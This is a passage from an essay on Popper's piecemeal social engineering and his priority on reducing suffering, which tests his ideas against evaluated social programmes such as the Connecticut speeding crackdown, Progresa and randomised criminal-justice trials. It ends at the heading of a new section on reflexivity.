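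Popper's best defence of the distinction is to separate what utopians believe from what they manage to do. Nobody can rebuild a society all at once, but people who believe they are doing so may govern differently. They may make so many changes that they can't trace the effects of each, or dismiss complaints as an unavoidable part of progress. This causal claim could be false. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution planned a whole system of government and still included a procedure for amending it. Popper's defence requires such planners to be less common than those who dismiss complaints.

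Other critics think the distinction is politically loaded. The Marxist Novack, in *Understanding History*, links piecemeal engineering to cold-war liberalism and says the political consequences of Popper's views improved his reputation in the West. That may explain why people liked the distinction, but it has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound. Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack* is cruder and abusive, but it makes a better point, that Popper could imagine total change only as a planner's scheme, never as something that grows out of the experience and shared interests of large numbers of people. Wilkie, who is much friendlier to Popper, speaks of his "conservative liberalism" without calling him a conservative.

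Popper's concessions about incomes and class structure count against the charge that he wanted to protect the existing order. But the word "utopian" puts the burden of proof on those who propose large changes. They have to explain how they will find their mistakes, while a government that leaves a bad institution alone may never have to. Cornelissen adds that once people have settled the fundamental constitutional questions, Popper seems to value disagreement only about means. That position is not very open to citizens who want to reopen one of those questions.

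### Scope and revisability

Treating scope and revisability as two separate scales removes much of the confusion. Scope is how many institutions a reform changes at once and how deeply it changes them. Revisability is how easily people can find and correct its faults. The health service was wide in scope and fairly revisable. A dam that floods one valley is narrow in scope but hard to revise, because the villagers can't get their old houses back if it proves a mistake. War communism, the Soviet policy before 1921, was wide in scope, and the people who suffered from it had few safe ways to object.

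With the two scales, Popper can still make a usable distinction, because he can say that the reforms to fear are wide ones that people cannot easily correct. The scales also make sense of his concessions about constitutions and class structure. But they don't provide the sharp boundary that the names "piecemeal" and "utopian" suggest. Without that boundary, he can't reject a proposal merely because it is large or because its author dreams of a perfect society. He has to show, in each case, that its scope will make its mistakes harder to find or repair.

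Popper could often show that small reforms make it easier to learn from mistakes, but a large reform can do this too. A country that frees its press and gives everyone the vote has made a very wide change, and people can afterwards correct its other policies more easily than before. If Popper prefers small reforms because they help people learn from mistakes, he has the same reason to support this large one.

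The piecemeal reformer also needs some picture of society as a whole. Shearmur argues that expert knowledge, though fallible, may show that people cannot remedy one evil while certain other arrangements stay in place. He thinks Popper underplayed such constraints. He reports that Peter Munz, who knew Popper in New Zealand, recalled Popper wishing that the economist Friedrich Hayek had written more about piecemeal engineering in *The Road to Serfdom* and less about such constraints.

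Traditions make even the scope of a reform hard to judge. In a later essay, Popper recalled that the chancellor of his university in New Zealand gave an excellent speech denouncing the university's neglect of research. He doubted that a speech could establish a tradition of research, however many people it convinced. Shearmur calls this a "Burkean constraint", after Edmund Burke, who attacked the French revolutionaries for trying to remake a society without regard to its inherited customs. If an institution works only because the people in it have certain habits, designing the institution does not produce those habits. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to design a new society from scratch, but also for a minister with one modest bill, who may need to change far more than the bill mentions.

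## Concrete evils first: the priority of reducing suffering

Even a minister with one modest bill has to decide what the bill is for. Popper argued that public policy should reduce suffering and injustice before it promotes happiness or an ideal. This rule of negative priority helps the minister only if the assumption of agreement holds.

### Three reasons for starting with misery

Utilitarians hold that people should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. In two endnotes to *The Open Society*, Popper proposed replacing this aim with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

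Popper's first reason for giving priority to reducing suffering was that a person who suffers makes a direct appeal for help, while nobody feels a similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. The contrast is convincing partly because the second person needs nothing. A girl who has never been to school may be cheerful, but most people would still say she has a claim to be taught. Popper himself told governments to fight illiteracy as they fight crime, although illiteracy does not always cause suffering. The appeal may come from how badly off someone is, whether or not they are suffering.

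Popper also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another person's pain. Utilitarians put both on a single scale, with pain as negative pleasure, so the enjoyment of a large enough crowd at a Roman arena could in principle make up for a fighter's suffering. Popper was surely right to reject this. But a town council that builds a swimming pool, mainly for pleasure, knows that somebody will eventually get hurt in it. If no pleasure could ever outweigh any pain, the council couldn't build the pool. The rule is more plausible for grave suffering, though then somebody has to decide what counts as grave. Popper admitted that rational argument can't completely settle the matter.

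His third reason was that people agree on evils more readily than on ideals. They know misery from experience, whereas new ways of being happy are "theoretical, unreal things" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Popper also feared that politicians who tried to make people happy would impose their own "higher" values on them, as if to save their souls. He wanted to leave happiness to private effort.

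The piecemeal reformer depends most on this third reason. In Brussels, Popper said that people can agree without much difficulty on the most intolerable evils of their society and on the most urgent reforms. The claim about reforms requires much more agreement, because people who condemn the same evil may disagree about its cause, what is worth giving up to remove it, and what should come first.

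People may also use the same word for different evils. Popper's list of evils included national oppression. In June 1947, the month he spoke, the British government announced its plan to partition India. The leaders of the Indian National Congress and the Muslim League all opposed national oppression, but the Congress leaders meant British rule, while many in the League were more afraid of what a Hindu majority would do after the British left.

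Popper's comparison can still hold in such cases, since agreement on evils may be hard to reach but easier than agreement on ideals. He also didn't expect people to agree already, so he advised reformers to choose the evil they thought most urgent and "try patiently to convince people that we can get rid of it". On this reading, he assumed only that people can come to agree through argument, which is more believable than assuming they already do, though persuading them may take decades.

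### The ruler with the painless weapon

The best-known objection to Popper's formula is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everybody now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally. The weapon would prevent all this suffering and cause none, so a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He added that, on the same view, a painless murder benefits the victim, and even a slightly painful one might, since most people's future toothache and illness far outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed.

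The objection applies to negative utilitarianism, which the philosopher Simon Knutsson takes to be the moral theory whose only prescription is to minimise suffering or negative well-being. According to Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument in Swedish in 1955, against Hedenius's own view that no good can make up for certain evils. Ordinary utilitarianism has a related difficulty, because it seems to give a ruler who could painlessly replace everybody with happier people a duty to do so. But that doesn't help negative utilitarianism, which gives the ruler no reason to replace the people at all.

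Popper called the reduction of suffering one principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", alongside tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and the fight against tyranny. He did not offer a complete moral theory. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later paper, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that for this reason a charitable reader should not take Popper for the kind of negative utilitarian R. N. Smart had attacked.

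R. N. Smart anticipated this defence and did not think the extra principles would stop the ruler. He argued that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and using the weapon would leave nobody to suffer later. Popper gives him some support by describing the fight against tyranny as an attempt to safeguard his other principles by law instead of relying on the kindness of rulers, which makes it sound like a means to something else. Smart added that even if the principles don't depend on reducing suffering, anybody who takes that aim seriously should let it override them.

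Tolerance gives Popper a better answer. He explained it as respect for the moral decisions of others, and in Brussels he demanded that everyone have the right to arrange his own life as far as the equal rights of others allow. People who want to go on living, even with toothache, have made such a decision, and the ruler who would kill them to end their suffering ignores it. This reply doesn't depend on adding up pain, and Popper cared about more than the total elsewhere too. When a shortage makes hunger unavoidable, he wanted people to share it as equally as possible, even though a government that did so might have to pass over a cheaper way of reducing the total. Also, if suffering matters because people appeal for help, it rarely justifies killing them, since few of them ask to die.

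As a fallibilist, Popper could also say that no ruler can be sure the weapon is painless, and that nobody would be left to correct a mistake. That is a good reason never to let a real ruler have such a weapon, but it does not answer Smart's argument. Smart stipulated that the weapon works, and most people think using it would be wrong even then.

The drawback of these replies is that once freedom and fairness count alongside suffering, a government can't settle every question by asking which policy causes the least suffering. In an epidemic, nearly everybody agrees that the disease is an evil, but they may still disagree bitterly about how long the government may keep healthy people at home. That disagreement is about how much freedom is worth, the sort of question Popper hoped to avoid by starting with evils.

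### Recognising an evil without an ideal

Calling something an evil requires some idea of the good, but that idea can be modest. A doctor has to know what a working leg can do to see that one is broken, but she does not need a picture of a perfect athlete. Likewise, someone who calls unemployment an evil assumes that people should be able to earn a living, which is far less than a blueprint for society.

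The economist Amartya Sen defended a similar position in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued against the approach of John Rawls, the American philosopher who began his theory of justice by describing the institutions of a perfectly just society. Sen thought people could compare real alternatives without such a description, just as they can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest.

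Sen also thought that a description of a perfectly just society would not be enough to compare imperfect ones. Two societies may fall short of the ideal in different respects, and someone who knows the ideal may still not know which shortfall is worse. Similarly, someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is in one sense closer to red. Sen observed that opponents of slavery could see it as an intolerable injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

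The philosopher A. John Simmons defended Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argued that reformers should aim for full justice, and so should consider where each step leads. If one of two foothills lies on the way to the summit and the other ends at a cliff, it hardly matters which is higher. Reformers who compare only the nearest options can't know whether today's gain will block a larger one later, and Simmons believed they need an ideal of justice to find out.

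British poor relief illustrates his point. Until 1918, people who received it generally lost the right to vote. A reformer who looked only at hunger would have counted the relief as a clear improvement, but one who believed that citizens should be equals would also have noticed that it deprived the poor of a way to press for anything better.

Sen could accept all of this, because losing the vote is an evil in its own right, and a reformer can weigh it against hunger without imagining a perfect society. Simmons has a stronger case where a step does no harm except to make later steps harder. But to use his advice, a reformer has to know both the ideal society and the steps that lead to it, and Popper had good reasons to doubt that anyone can see so far ahead. Sen's argument is therefore enough to support the claim Popper needed, that people can recognise an evil without a blueprint. It is much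 less helpful for deciding the order of reforms, a problem that Gerald Gaus later studied for cases where one reform depends on another.

### Four tests of concreteness

Popper said in Brussels that an evil is concrete when people experience it here and now, and those who are spared meet others every day who can describe it to them. This suggests that a concrete evil is present, that particular people suffer from it and can report it, and that most people would agree to remove it. Popper interpreted "present" a little broadly, since he thought that our immediate duties are to the living generation and the next.

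Unemployment meets all four conditions, but it didn't always. Many people in Victorian Britain blamed a man's lack of work on his character. William Beveridge gave his 1909 book *Unemployment* the subtitle *A Problem of Industry* because he thought the causes lay largely in how employers hired. Unemployed men already knew they had no wages, but before the public would treat this as an evil for the government to remove, somebody had to show that it was not simply the men's own fault.

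Slavery is a harder case for Popper. In the 1780s it existed in Britain's Caribbean colonies, and its victims were easy to identify and could describe it. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his autobiography in London in 1789. But few people in Britain met a slave every day, and colonial courts generally refused to hear slaves' testimony against white people. In 1791 the House of Commons voted by 163 to 88 against abolishing even the slave trade.

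So most of the people who had a say did not agree. But more than four in five people in Jamaica were slaves, so most people on the island presumably wanted slavery to end. Whether an evil is "widely agreed" depends on whose views are counted, and the views of those who suffer the worst evils are often left out.

Popper's test of whether others would change places with the sufferers can show that a life is miserable, but it can't make anyone accept that the person living it has an equal claim to something better. No slave owner wanted to be a slave, yet an owner could admit this and still see nothing to correct if he believed that slaves were a different sort of person. Popper knew of such a case. He wrote about a movement against slavery in ancient Athens, and quoted the historian W. W. Tarn on Aristotle's opinion that all barbarians were "slaves by nature".

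Slavery was an evil before enough voters noticed, so agreement is better understood as a condition for removing an evil by democratic means than as part of what makes it an evil. Popper's advice to persuade people patiently fits the abolitionists well. They formed a committee to campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament ended the trade in 1807. In the meantime, slaves had to wait for strangers to change their minds.

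Sometimes people who are suffering do not complain. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a public health institute surveyed widows and widowers near Calcutta. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. He thought they had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw poor health as something to complain about.

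This casts doubt on Popper's claim that those who suffer can judge for themselves. A doctor could examine the widows, and Popper listed disease as an evil whether or not the patient complained. But an official who decides that contented people are really miserable is doing what Popper feared politicians with "higher" values would do. One partial safeguard is to offer treatment without forcing it, and to ask the women again afterwards. If they then say that they had been ill for years, they are still judging for themselves, only later.

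Loss of political freedom fits the four criteria worst. Suppose that a popular president cancels the next election during a boom, but arrests nobody and leaves the newspapers open, and wages keep rising. The change has already happened, but it affects every citizen alike, so there is no particular victim. Citizens can report that they have lost the vote, but not that they are suffering from it, and most of them may not mind. By these criteria the loss is barely a concrete evil, yet Popper, who rejected even benevolent tyrants, would have considered it among the worst evils.

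### Tyranny and economic power as evils

Popper's idea of an evil was wider than felt suffering. In the introduction to *The Open Society* he named war as an evil, and also "the tyranny of the petty official". An essay in *Partisan Review* (1959) quotes him as wanting to fight "concrete forms of injustice or exploitation" as well as avoidable suffering such as poverty. Exploitation can occur without felt suffering, as when an exploited worker has never known anything else and does not mind.

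Popper argued that unlimited freedom destroys itself, because if nobody is restrained, the strong can force the weak to serve them. He set out this "paradox of freedom" in a note reprinted as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, and extended it to economic life in the second volume of *The Open Society*. A man with more food than he needs can make a starving man accept servitude "freely", without using violence. Popper therefore wanted the state to limit economic power by law, as it limits physical force. He did not share the Marxist belief in what *The Politics of Democracy* calls the "omnipotence of economic power", because he thought a democratic government could control it.

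Suppose one man owns the mine, the only shop and all the houses in a remote town. If he is kind, years may pass before anyone suffers from this. But a miner knows that if he quarrels with the owner, he can lose his job, his credit and his home in one afternoon. He can tell an inspector what he would never dare to ask for. The evil is concrete in the sense that people can say who depends on whom and what they cannot safely refuse, even if no one is in pain. The citizens under the popular president could also say whether they have any way of removing him.

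Popper could revise his criteria along these lines without bringing back a blueprint, but his reasons for putting evils first would then support him less well. A contented miner makes no direct appeal for help. Agreement is also harder to reach than it is about hunger, because people must accept that an arrangement can be dangerous before it has hurt anybody. The owner will say that he built the town and has always treated his men well, and many of the miners may agree. (With a gradual loss of human influence to AI, there might not even be an owner to point to.) A reformer who wants to limit the owner's power therefore has to win an argument about what the owner or his heirs could do in the future, before any of the miners has a complaint.

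## Reforms as experiments: what evaluated programmes have shown

After a government changes an institution to reduce some evil, somebody has to find out whether the change worked. In the hypothetical insurance fund example, the ministry only had to compare its results with its forecast. In real life, many other things change at the same time, and Popper gave politicians little practical advice on how to tell the effects of a reform from luck.

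In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to try out programmes against specific social problems, learn whether they work, and then keep, change or drop them. This is very close to Popper's method, and Campbell cited Popper on the competitive scrutiny that makes science objective. He thought that governments only imagined they were already doing this, and wrote that most programmes ended without an evaluation that anyone could interpret.

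### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

In 1955 a record 324 people died on the roads of Connecticut. Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with an unusually severe crackdown on speeding, and in 1956 deaths fell to 284. Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives, cutting deaths by 12.3 per cent, and that the programme was definitely worthwhile.

He was assuming that without the crackdown 324 people would have died in 1956 as well. Campbell, who studied the case with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, looked for other explanations for the fall in deaths. Perhaps 1956 was a dry year, with fewer accidents in rain and snow, or perhaps more drivers had started to use seat belts. Deaths also rose and fell every year without any crackdown. When Campbell plotted the figures for 1951 to 1959, the drop in 1956 was the largest, but only by a trivial amount.

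Ribicoff ordered the crackdown because road deaths in 1955 had been so high, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a better one whatever anybody does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose that chance alone decided how many people died each year, and that a governor always acted after the worst year in five. The sixth year could be worse only if it was the highest of the six, and each year is equally likely to be the highest. Deaths would therefore fall five times out of six, even though the governor's action had no effect. Real road deaths don't depend on chance alone, but Campbell thought that regression to the mean explained at least part of the fall in 1956.

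A comparison of one year with the next can't separate these explanations. Campbell therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the pattern of figures over many years before a reform with the pattern afterwards. In Connecticut, deaths had risen unevenly until 1955 and then fell every year until 1959. He also compared Connecticut with Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey, which had similar weather and the same new cars. Deaths fell there too in 1956, but Connecticut's death rate had been rising towards theirs before the crackdown and fell faster than theirs afterwards. Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, tested the monthly figures and found a shift too large to be explained by ordinary fluctuation. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but he did not credit it with saving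 all 40 lives.

The same records also showed some drawbacks. The police caught more people driving after they had lost their licences, and judges may have become more lenient because the penalty was so harsh.

Campbell warned that this method can detect only abrupt and decisive changes. If a government introduces a reform gradually, nobody can distinguish its effects from those of everything else that is slowly changing. This is a problem for Popper's argument, because a cautious government might introduce a reform so gradually that it learns nothing from it. But a reform can be narrow in scope and still start suddenly. Ribicoff, for example, changed a single policy all at once. If he had raised the penalties a little each year for ten years, drivers might have minded less, but Campbell could not have detected the effect.

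### Why officials avoid finding out

Campbell understood why politicians would rather declare a reform successful than evaluate it. They usually promote it as if it were certain to work, so an honest evaluation can do them little good and a lot of harm. He called such people "trapped administrators" and gave them mock advice on making a reform look successful. They should start in the worst year and place, where things can hardly get worse, and collect grateful letters from the people they have helped. If they run a training course, they should compare those who finished with those who dropped out, since the finishers were more determined to begin with.

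He contrasted them with experimental administrators, who commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. Such an official tells voters that the problem is serious, that she will try one policy for five years, and that she will switch to another if it hasn't helped. If the first policy fails, she has still kept her word, so she can safely let other people measure the results.

Popper relied on elections to make governments learn, since a party that fears defeat has a reason to correct its mistakes. Campbell described how the same fear can make a government hide them. If the opposition will quote every failed trial at the next election, a minister may prefer not to run any. Campbell nevertheless wanted evaluation to remain part of politics, with the opposition able to add its own measures of success and both parties auditing the records.

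### Drawing lots

Campbell thought that governments should run randomised trials whenever they could. In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets a programme. Because only chance decides, the two groups are alike on average, even in things that nobody has measured, such as motivation. They also live through the same weather and recessions, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the programme. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, imagines 200 people who apply for a drug treatment programme with 100 places. If the treatment is useless, 22 people in one group and 24 in the other might easily fail a drug test a year later. A gap of 15 against 30 would arise by chance in only one or two trials in a hundred, and researchers would call it statistically significant.

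Some trials withhold help from people in order to study them. Campbell defended this against the charge of cruelty by arguing that many good things are scarce anyway. When researchers tested the Salk polio vaccine in the 1950s, there was not enough for every child, so most would have gone without it that year even if there had been no trial. Campbell thought a lottery was the fairest way to share something scarce. If a government means to help everybody eventually, it can draw lots to decide who comes first.

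In 1997 Mexico's government began Progresa, which paid poor rural mothers as long as their children went to school and the family visited a health clinic. To test the programme, the government drew lots among 506 villages. Families in 320 of them began to receive money in 1998, while those in the other 186 waited until about the end of 1999. The economist T. Paul Schultz found that enrolment among children who had just finished primary school rose by about 11 percentage points, from 58 per cent.

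Santiago Levy, the finance official who had designed Progresa, wanted evidence that would help it outlast the government, because Mexican presidents tended to scrap their predecessors' poverty programmes. In 2000 the governing party lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years. The new government kept the programme, renamed it and extended it to the cities, and many other countries copied it. It is hard to know how much the evaluation results contributed to the programme's survival and spread, since a programme that pays millions of families also has other sources of support.

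### The iron law

Progresa is famous partly because such clear successes are rare. The sociologist Peter Rossi looked back on two decades of American evaluations and proposed an "iron law" that the best guess about the effect of any large social programme is zero. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, added a "stainless steel law" that a better designed evaluation is more likely to find no effect. He was partly joking, and Center for Global Development's *Rossi's Rules* (2009) quotes him admitting that this was a "dramatic but slightly overdrawn view". But Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, found that failures far outnumber successes and that the benefits are rarely large.

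Stevenson, who teaches law and economics at the University of Virginia, makes this argument in detail about criminal justice. She relies largely on a 2006 survey in which the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh collected 122 randomised trials from the previous fifty years. The programmes ranged from counselling and job training to boot camps. In 29 of the trials, or 24 per cent, researchers found a statistically significant effect in the direction they wanted. In 77 trials the estimated effect was at least in that direction, which Stevenson calls only slightly better than a coin flip.

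Some of the programmes probably worked, because if none had, chance would have produced only about three significant successes, not 29. To get 29 by luck, researchers would have had to run more than a thousand trials and leave nearly all of them unpublished. Estimating how many programmes worked requires knowing the size of the trials, because small trials often miss real effects. If the trials could detect a useful effect four times out of five, a little over a quarter of the programmes must have worked to produce 29 successes. If they could detect it only two times out of five, more than half must have worked. But if every programme had worked, even such weak trials would have produced about 49 successes.

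Some of the successes also disappeared when researchers tried to repeat them. In Minneapolis in the 1980s, police officers answering domestic violence calls decided at random whether to arrest the suspect or to give advice and order the couple to separate. Arrested suspects committed fewer further offences over the next six months, and states across the country used the result to support mandatory arrest laws. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, then paid for six more trials in other places, but only one showed a significant benefit.

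Something similar happened with Project HOPE, a scheme for people on probation in Hawaii. Someone who failed a drug test went to jail immediately, but only for a day or so. In a randomised trial, the scheme greatly reduced drug use and time in jail, and about 160 places soon started programmes based on it. Later trials at five sites on the mainland found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation, but some places went on adopting the scheme.

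Stevenson explains this record by what she calls stabilising forces. A programme may change one part of a person's life for a while, but their family, neighbourhood and prospects stay the same and tend to pull them back onto their old path. In Social Science Space's *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don't Work*, she limits her claim to the limited kind of programme that researchers can test by random assignment, and doesn't say that nothing ever works. Such programmes can include giving people money but not changing their social class, which researchers can't assign at random.

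A more recent trial found a similar pattern outside criminal justice. In 2018 and 2019, the American study Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 poor mothers of newborns and randomly assigned them to receive either $333 or $20 a month. In 2025 it reported that the two groups of children did not differ significantly at age four in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity, although the mothers who received the larger payment had nearly $3,800 more a year to live on.

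That extra income matters for judging Popper. Stevenson points out that researchers rarely test a programme's direct effect, because they think it is obvious. They take for granted that a subsidised job employs someone, and test whether that person is still working years later or commits fewer crimes. Rossi's "zinc law" was that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. But Popper told governments to relieve present misery first, and unemployment insurance does that by paying people who have no wages. Even if the payments don't permanently change anybody's life, the insurance has still done much of what he wanted.

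Stevenson herself suggests that reformers might concentrate on immediate and direct benefits, but this doesn't help with every evil. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, a reply to her, says that reducing reoffending "cannot be eaten from a plate". A government that wants less crime has to change what people do later, and researchers have often failed to find effects of that kind.

### Published results and ordinary results

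Even published successes may be smaller than they look. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares two sets of trials of "nudges", small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid bill. One set came from academic journals, and the other included all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

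DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. Suppose a new letter actually persuades an extra 1.4 per cent of people to pay, and many researchers test it in trials so small that only a gain of about 8 percentage points counts as significant. Most will find nothing significant and may never publish. A few will get a gain of 8 points or more by luck, and their results will be published. The published average can then be several times too high even if no researcher cheats. DellaVigna and Linos report in an appendix that only 16 of the 126 government trials had become academic papers.

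This makes it harder for a society as a whole to see how well its reforms work. Each researcher can see the result of her own trial, but a minister who reads the journals sees mainly the trials with lucky results. Still, a gain of 1.4 percentage points is worth having when it costs almost nothing. If a city sends the better letter to a million people, another 14,000 of them will respond.

### Late effects and effects on other people

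Some effects take so long to appear that a government may abandon a programme first. From 1994, the United States ran a housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity in five cities. About 4,600 families in very poor public housing entered a lottery, and some were offered rent vouchers on condition that they moved to an area where fewer than one person in ten was poor. Ten to fifteen years later, parents offered these vouchers were in somewhat better health but earned no more than the others, and their children had done no better at school.

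Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz then looked up the children's later earnings in tax records. Their 2016 paper, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, reported that those who had moved before the age of 13 earned 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. Those who had moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost a little. A government that judged the experiment after ten years would have missed its largest benefit, because the children had not grown up yet. Popper hoped to learn quickly from small reforms, but the results of a reform that helps children may not be known for twenty years, by which time the cities and their housing have changed.

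A programme can also look successful in a trial because it harms people who aren't in it. Suppose a town has ten vacancies and fifty people looking for work. If an agency coaches half of them, more of the coached group than the uncoached group may get jobs, and a simple trial will make the coaching look effective. But there are still only ten vacancies, so each extra job for a coached person is one fewer for the people who weren't coached.

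In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers in France came at the expense of others. They studied young, educated people in 235 local areas who had been looking for work for some time. They drew lots twice, first to decide what share of the jobseekers in each area would be offered help from a private agency (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), and then to choose which people would be offered it. This let them compare people who were not offered help in areas where many others were with people in areas where nobody was. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but the gain soon faded. It also came partly at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered help, especially where jobs were scarce.

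An ordinary trial in one area would have missed this, because the people who lost out would have been its comparison group. Stevenson raises a related doubt about Moving to Opportunity. If a government moved enough poor families into a prosperous neighbourhood, the neighbourhood would change, and the earlier results might no longer apply.

### What cities do with the results

Finding out what works is of little use if nobody acts on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) examined whether 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of nudges between 2015 and 2019 were using what they had tested. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the changes were cheap, the cities had helped to design them, and each city had evidence from its own residents. Even so, the cities had adopted only 27 per cent of the changes.

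The trial results made little difference to which changes the cities adopted. They adopted 10 of the 33 changes that had a significant benefit (30 per cent) and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or made things worse (25 per cent). Researchers and officials had predicted 47 and 11 per cent. Because there were so few trials, the true effect of evidence on adoption may be larger than this difference. The cities adopted 38 per cent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 per cent of those with the smallest, but that difference could also be due to chance.

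Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered much more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that reworded an existing letter, but in only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new letter. In the other 46, they stopped writing to people. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. An existing letter goes out every month because sending it is somebody's job, and changing the words is easy. After the trial of a new letter, nobody has the job of sending it. The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every change that worked.

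Popper saw responsiveness mainly as a question of power, and his remedy for rulers who ignored criticism was to dismiss them. But no official in these cities needed to suppress a finding or silence a critic, and hardly any voters will choose a mayor because of a reminder about parking fines. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees wanted their leaders to make adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

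The finding about existing letters supports Popper in one respect. Cities were fairly good at keeping improvements to something they already did, which is the most modest kind of piecemeal reform, but they were bad at keeping anything that needed a new routine, however small.

### Where China tries out its policies

China's government tests policies on a much larger scale. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied 633 policies that central ministries first tried in some regions, such as carbon trading and insurance against crop failure. DellaVigna and colleagues report that the ministries later introduced 54 per cent of these policies nationally, twice the adoption rate in their own study of American cities.

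China's central government often drew the wrong lesson from its policy experiments. Wang and Yang found that in more than 80 per cent of the experiments, the chosen places were richer than average. Local politicians who hoped for promotion also put extra money and effort into making an experiment succeed, which other places could not match when the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results. It might then extend a scheme that had worked in a rich coastal city with an ambitious mayor to a poor inland county that lacked both advantages.

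Campbell's trapped administrator chose the worst place for a reform because it would probably improve anyway, while Chinese ministries mostly chose good places, where a policy was likely to do well whether or not it would help elsewhere. Both could have avoided the mistake by using a method Campbell suggested, in which politicians lobby over which areas should be eligible for a pilot project, as they would in any case, and a public lottery then chooses between matched pairs.

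Popper expected a powerful central planner to lose touch with the facts because frightened people would not complain. In Wang and Yang's account, ambition can also distort the information that planners receive, since officials whose careers depend on the central government will show its leaders what they hope to see. This can happen in democracies too, because a mayor who wants to become governor also needs successes, but opposition parties and newspapers have more reason to question why a pilot project was placed in a province's richest town.

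### Whether the failures count against Popper

Popper recommended small reforms as a way to remove evils, but these trials suggest that many small reforms remove very little. If so, a society could try one modest programme after another for fifty years, evaluate each honestly, and still have most of its original problems.

Popper's defenders can reply that he never expected most attempts to succeed. In his account of science, people learn by proposing answers and discarding the ones that fail. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) quotes the health economist Sherry Glied, who points out that fewer than 2 per cent of the drugs that academics investigate in preclinical trials reach the market. Few people would conclude from this that medical research is useless. In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, the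 criminologist Aaron Chalfin makes a similar argument by comparing evaluation with profit, since a useless social programme can run for years unless somebody tests it, whereas a business soon finds out that it is losing money.

Discovering that a programme fails can also do good directly. The American programme Scared Straight took teenagers to visit prisons to frighten them away from crime. Researchers who combined the results of its randomised trials found that the programme probably made teenagers more likely to offend. *The Case for Optimism* credits such findings with helping to phase out Scared Straight and D.A.R.E., a programme in which police officers warned schoolchildren about drugs. Without the trials, both would have looked like sensible attempts to fight a concrete evil.

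This is a good defence of Popper's method, but removing errors reduces an evil only if some of the attempts work and governments keep those. Suppose a government tries 100 programmes and 25 work, roughly the share of significant successes in Stevenson's data. If it keeps those 25 and drops the rest, it will make steady progress even though most of its ideas were bad. But if it adopts 27 of the 100 with little regard to the results, as the American cities did with their letters, it will end up with about 7 that work and 20 that don't. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine results from crime programmes and city letters, but they suggest that the failure to act on results is a bigger problem for Popper than the failure of most reforms.

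The same point weakens another of Glied's arguments. She thinks we should expect modest effects because most social problems are very old, and earlier reformers would probably have adopted any simple measure that worked well. That may be true of school attendance and clean water. But if a city can stop sending a letter that worked because it was nobody's job to send it, earlier governments may have abandoned better ideas for equally poor reasons.

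The trials also cover only part of what Popper meant by piecemeal reform. He recommended national insurance, budgets that prevent depressions, and legal limits on economic power. Stevenson's 122 trials are mostly of programmes that try to change individual people, so they provide little evidence about changes to institutions that affect everyone. Researchers can't randomly assign some citizens to live under a different central bank, for example. To evaluate such changes, a government usually has to use methods like Campbell's in Connecticut, which give less certain answers.

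Weak results from small programmes do not show that bigger ones would work, either. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig, also quoted by Conversable Economist, complain that people who call for "bold and broad" reforms often have no evidence for them. Stevenson partly agrees, accepting that nobody can test a systemic reform on a small scale first. She regards such reform, with its uncertainties, as one option for people who want lasting change.

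A failed trial is most useful when it leads to a better explanation. Some people think Project HOPE succeeded in Hawaii and failed on the mainland because the original judge was skilled and enthusiastic. Some evidence on this comes from another randomised trial, which researchers ran in Hawaii with the same judge between 2014 and 2016. People in the programme failed fewer drug tests than the control group, and the police arrested fewer of them on new charges. But they had as many arrests overall and spent as many days in jail, so the judge can explain at most part of the original success.

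## When people respond to the reform: reflexivity and the Lucas critique

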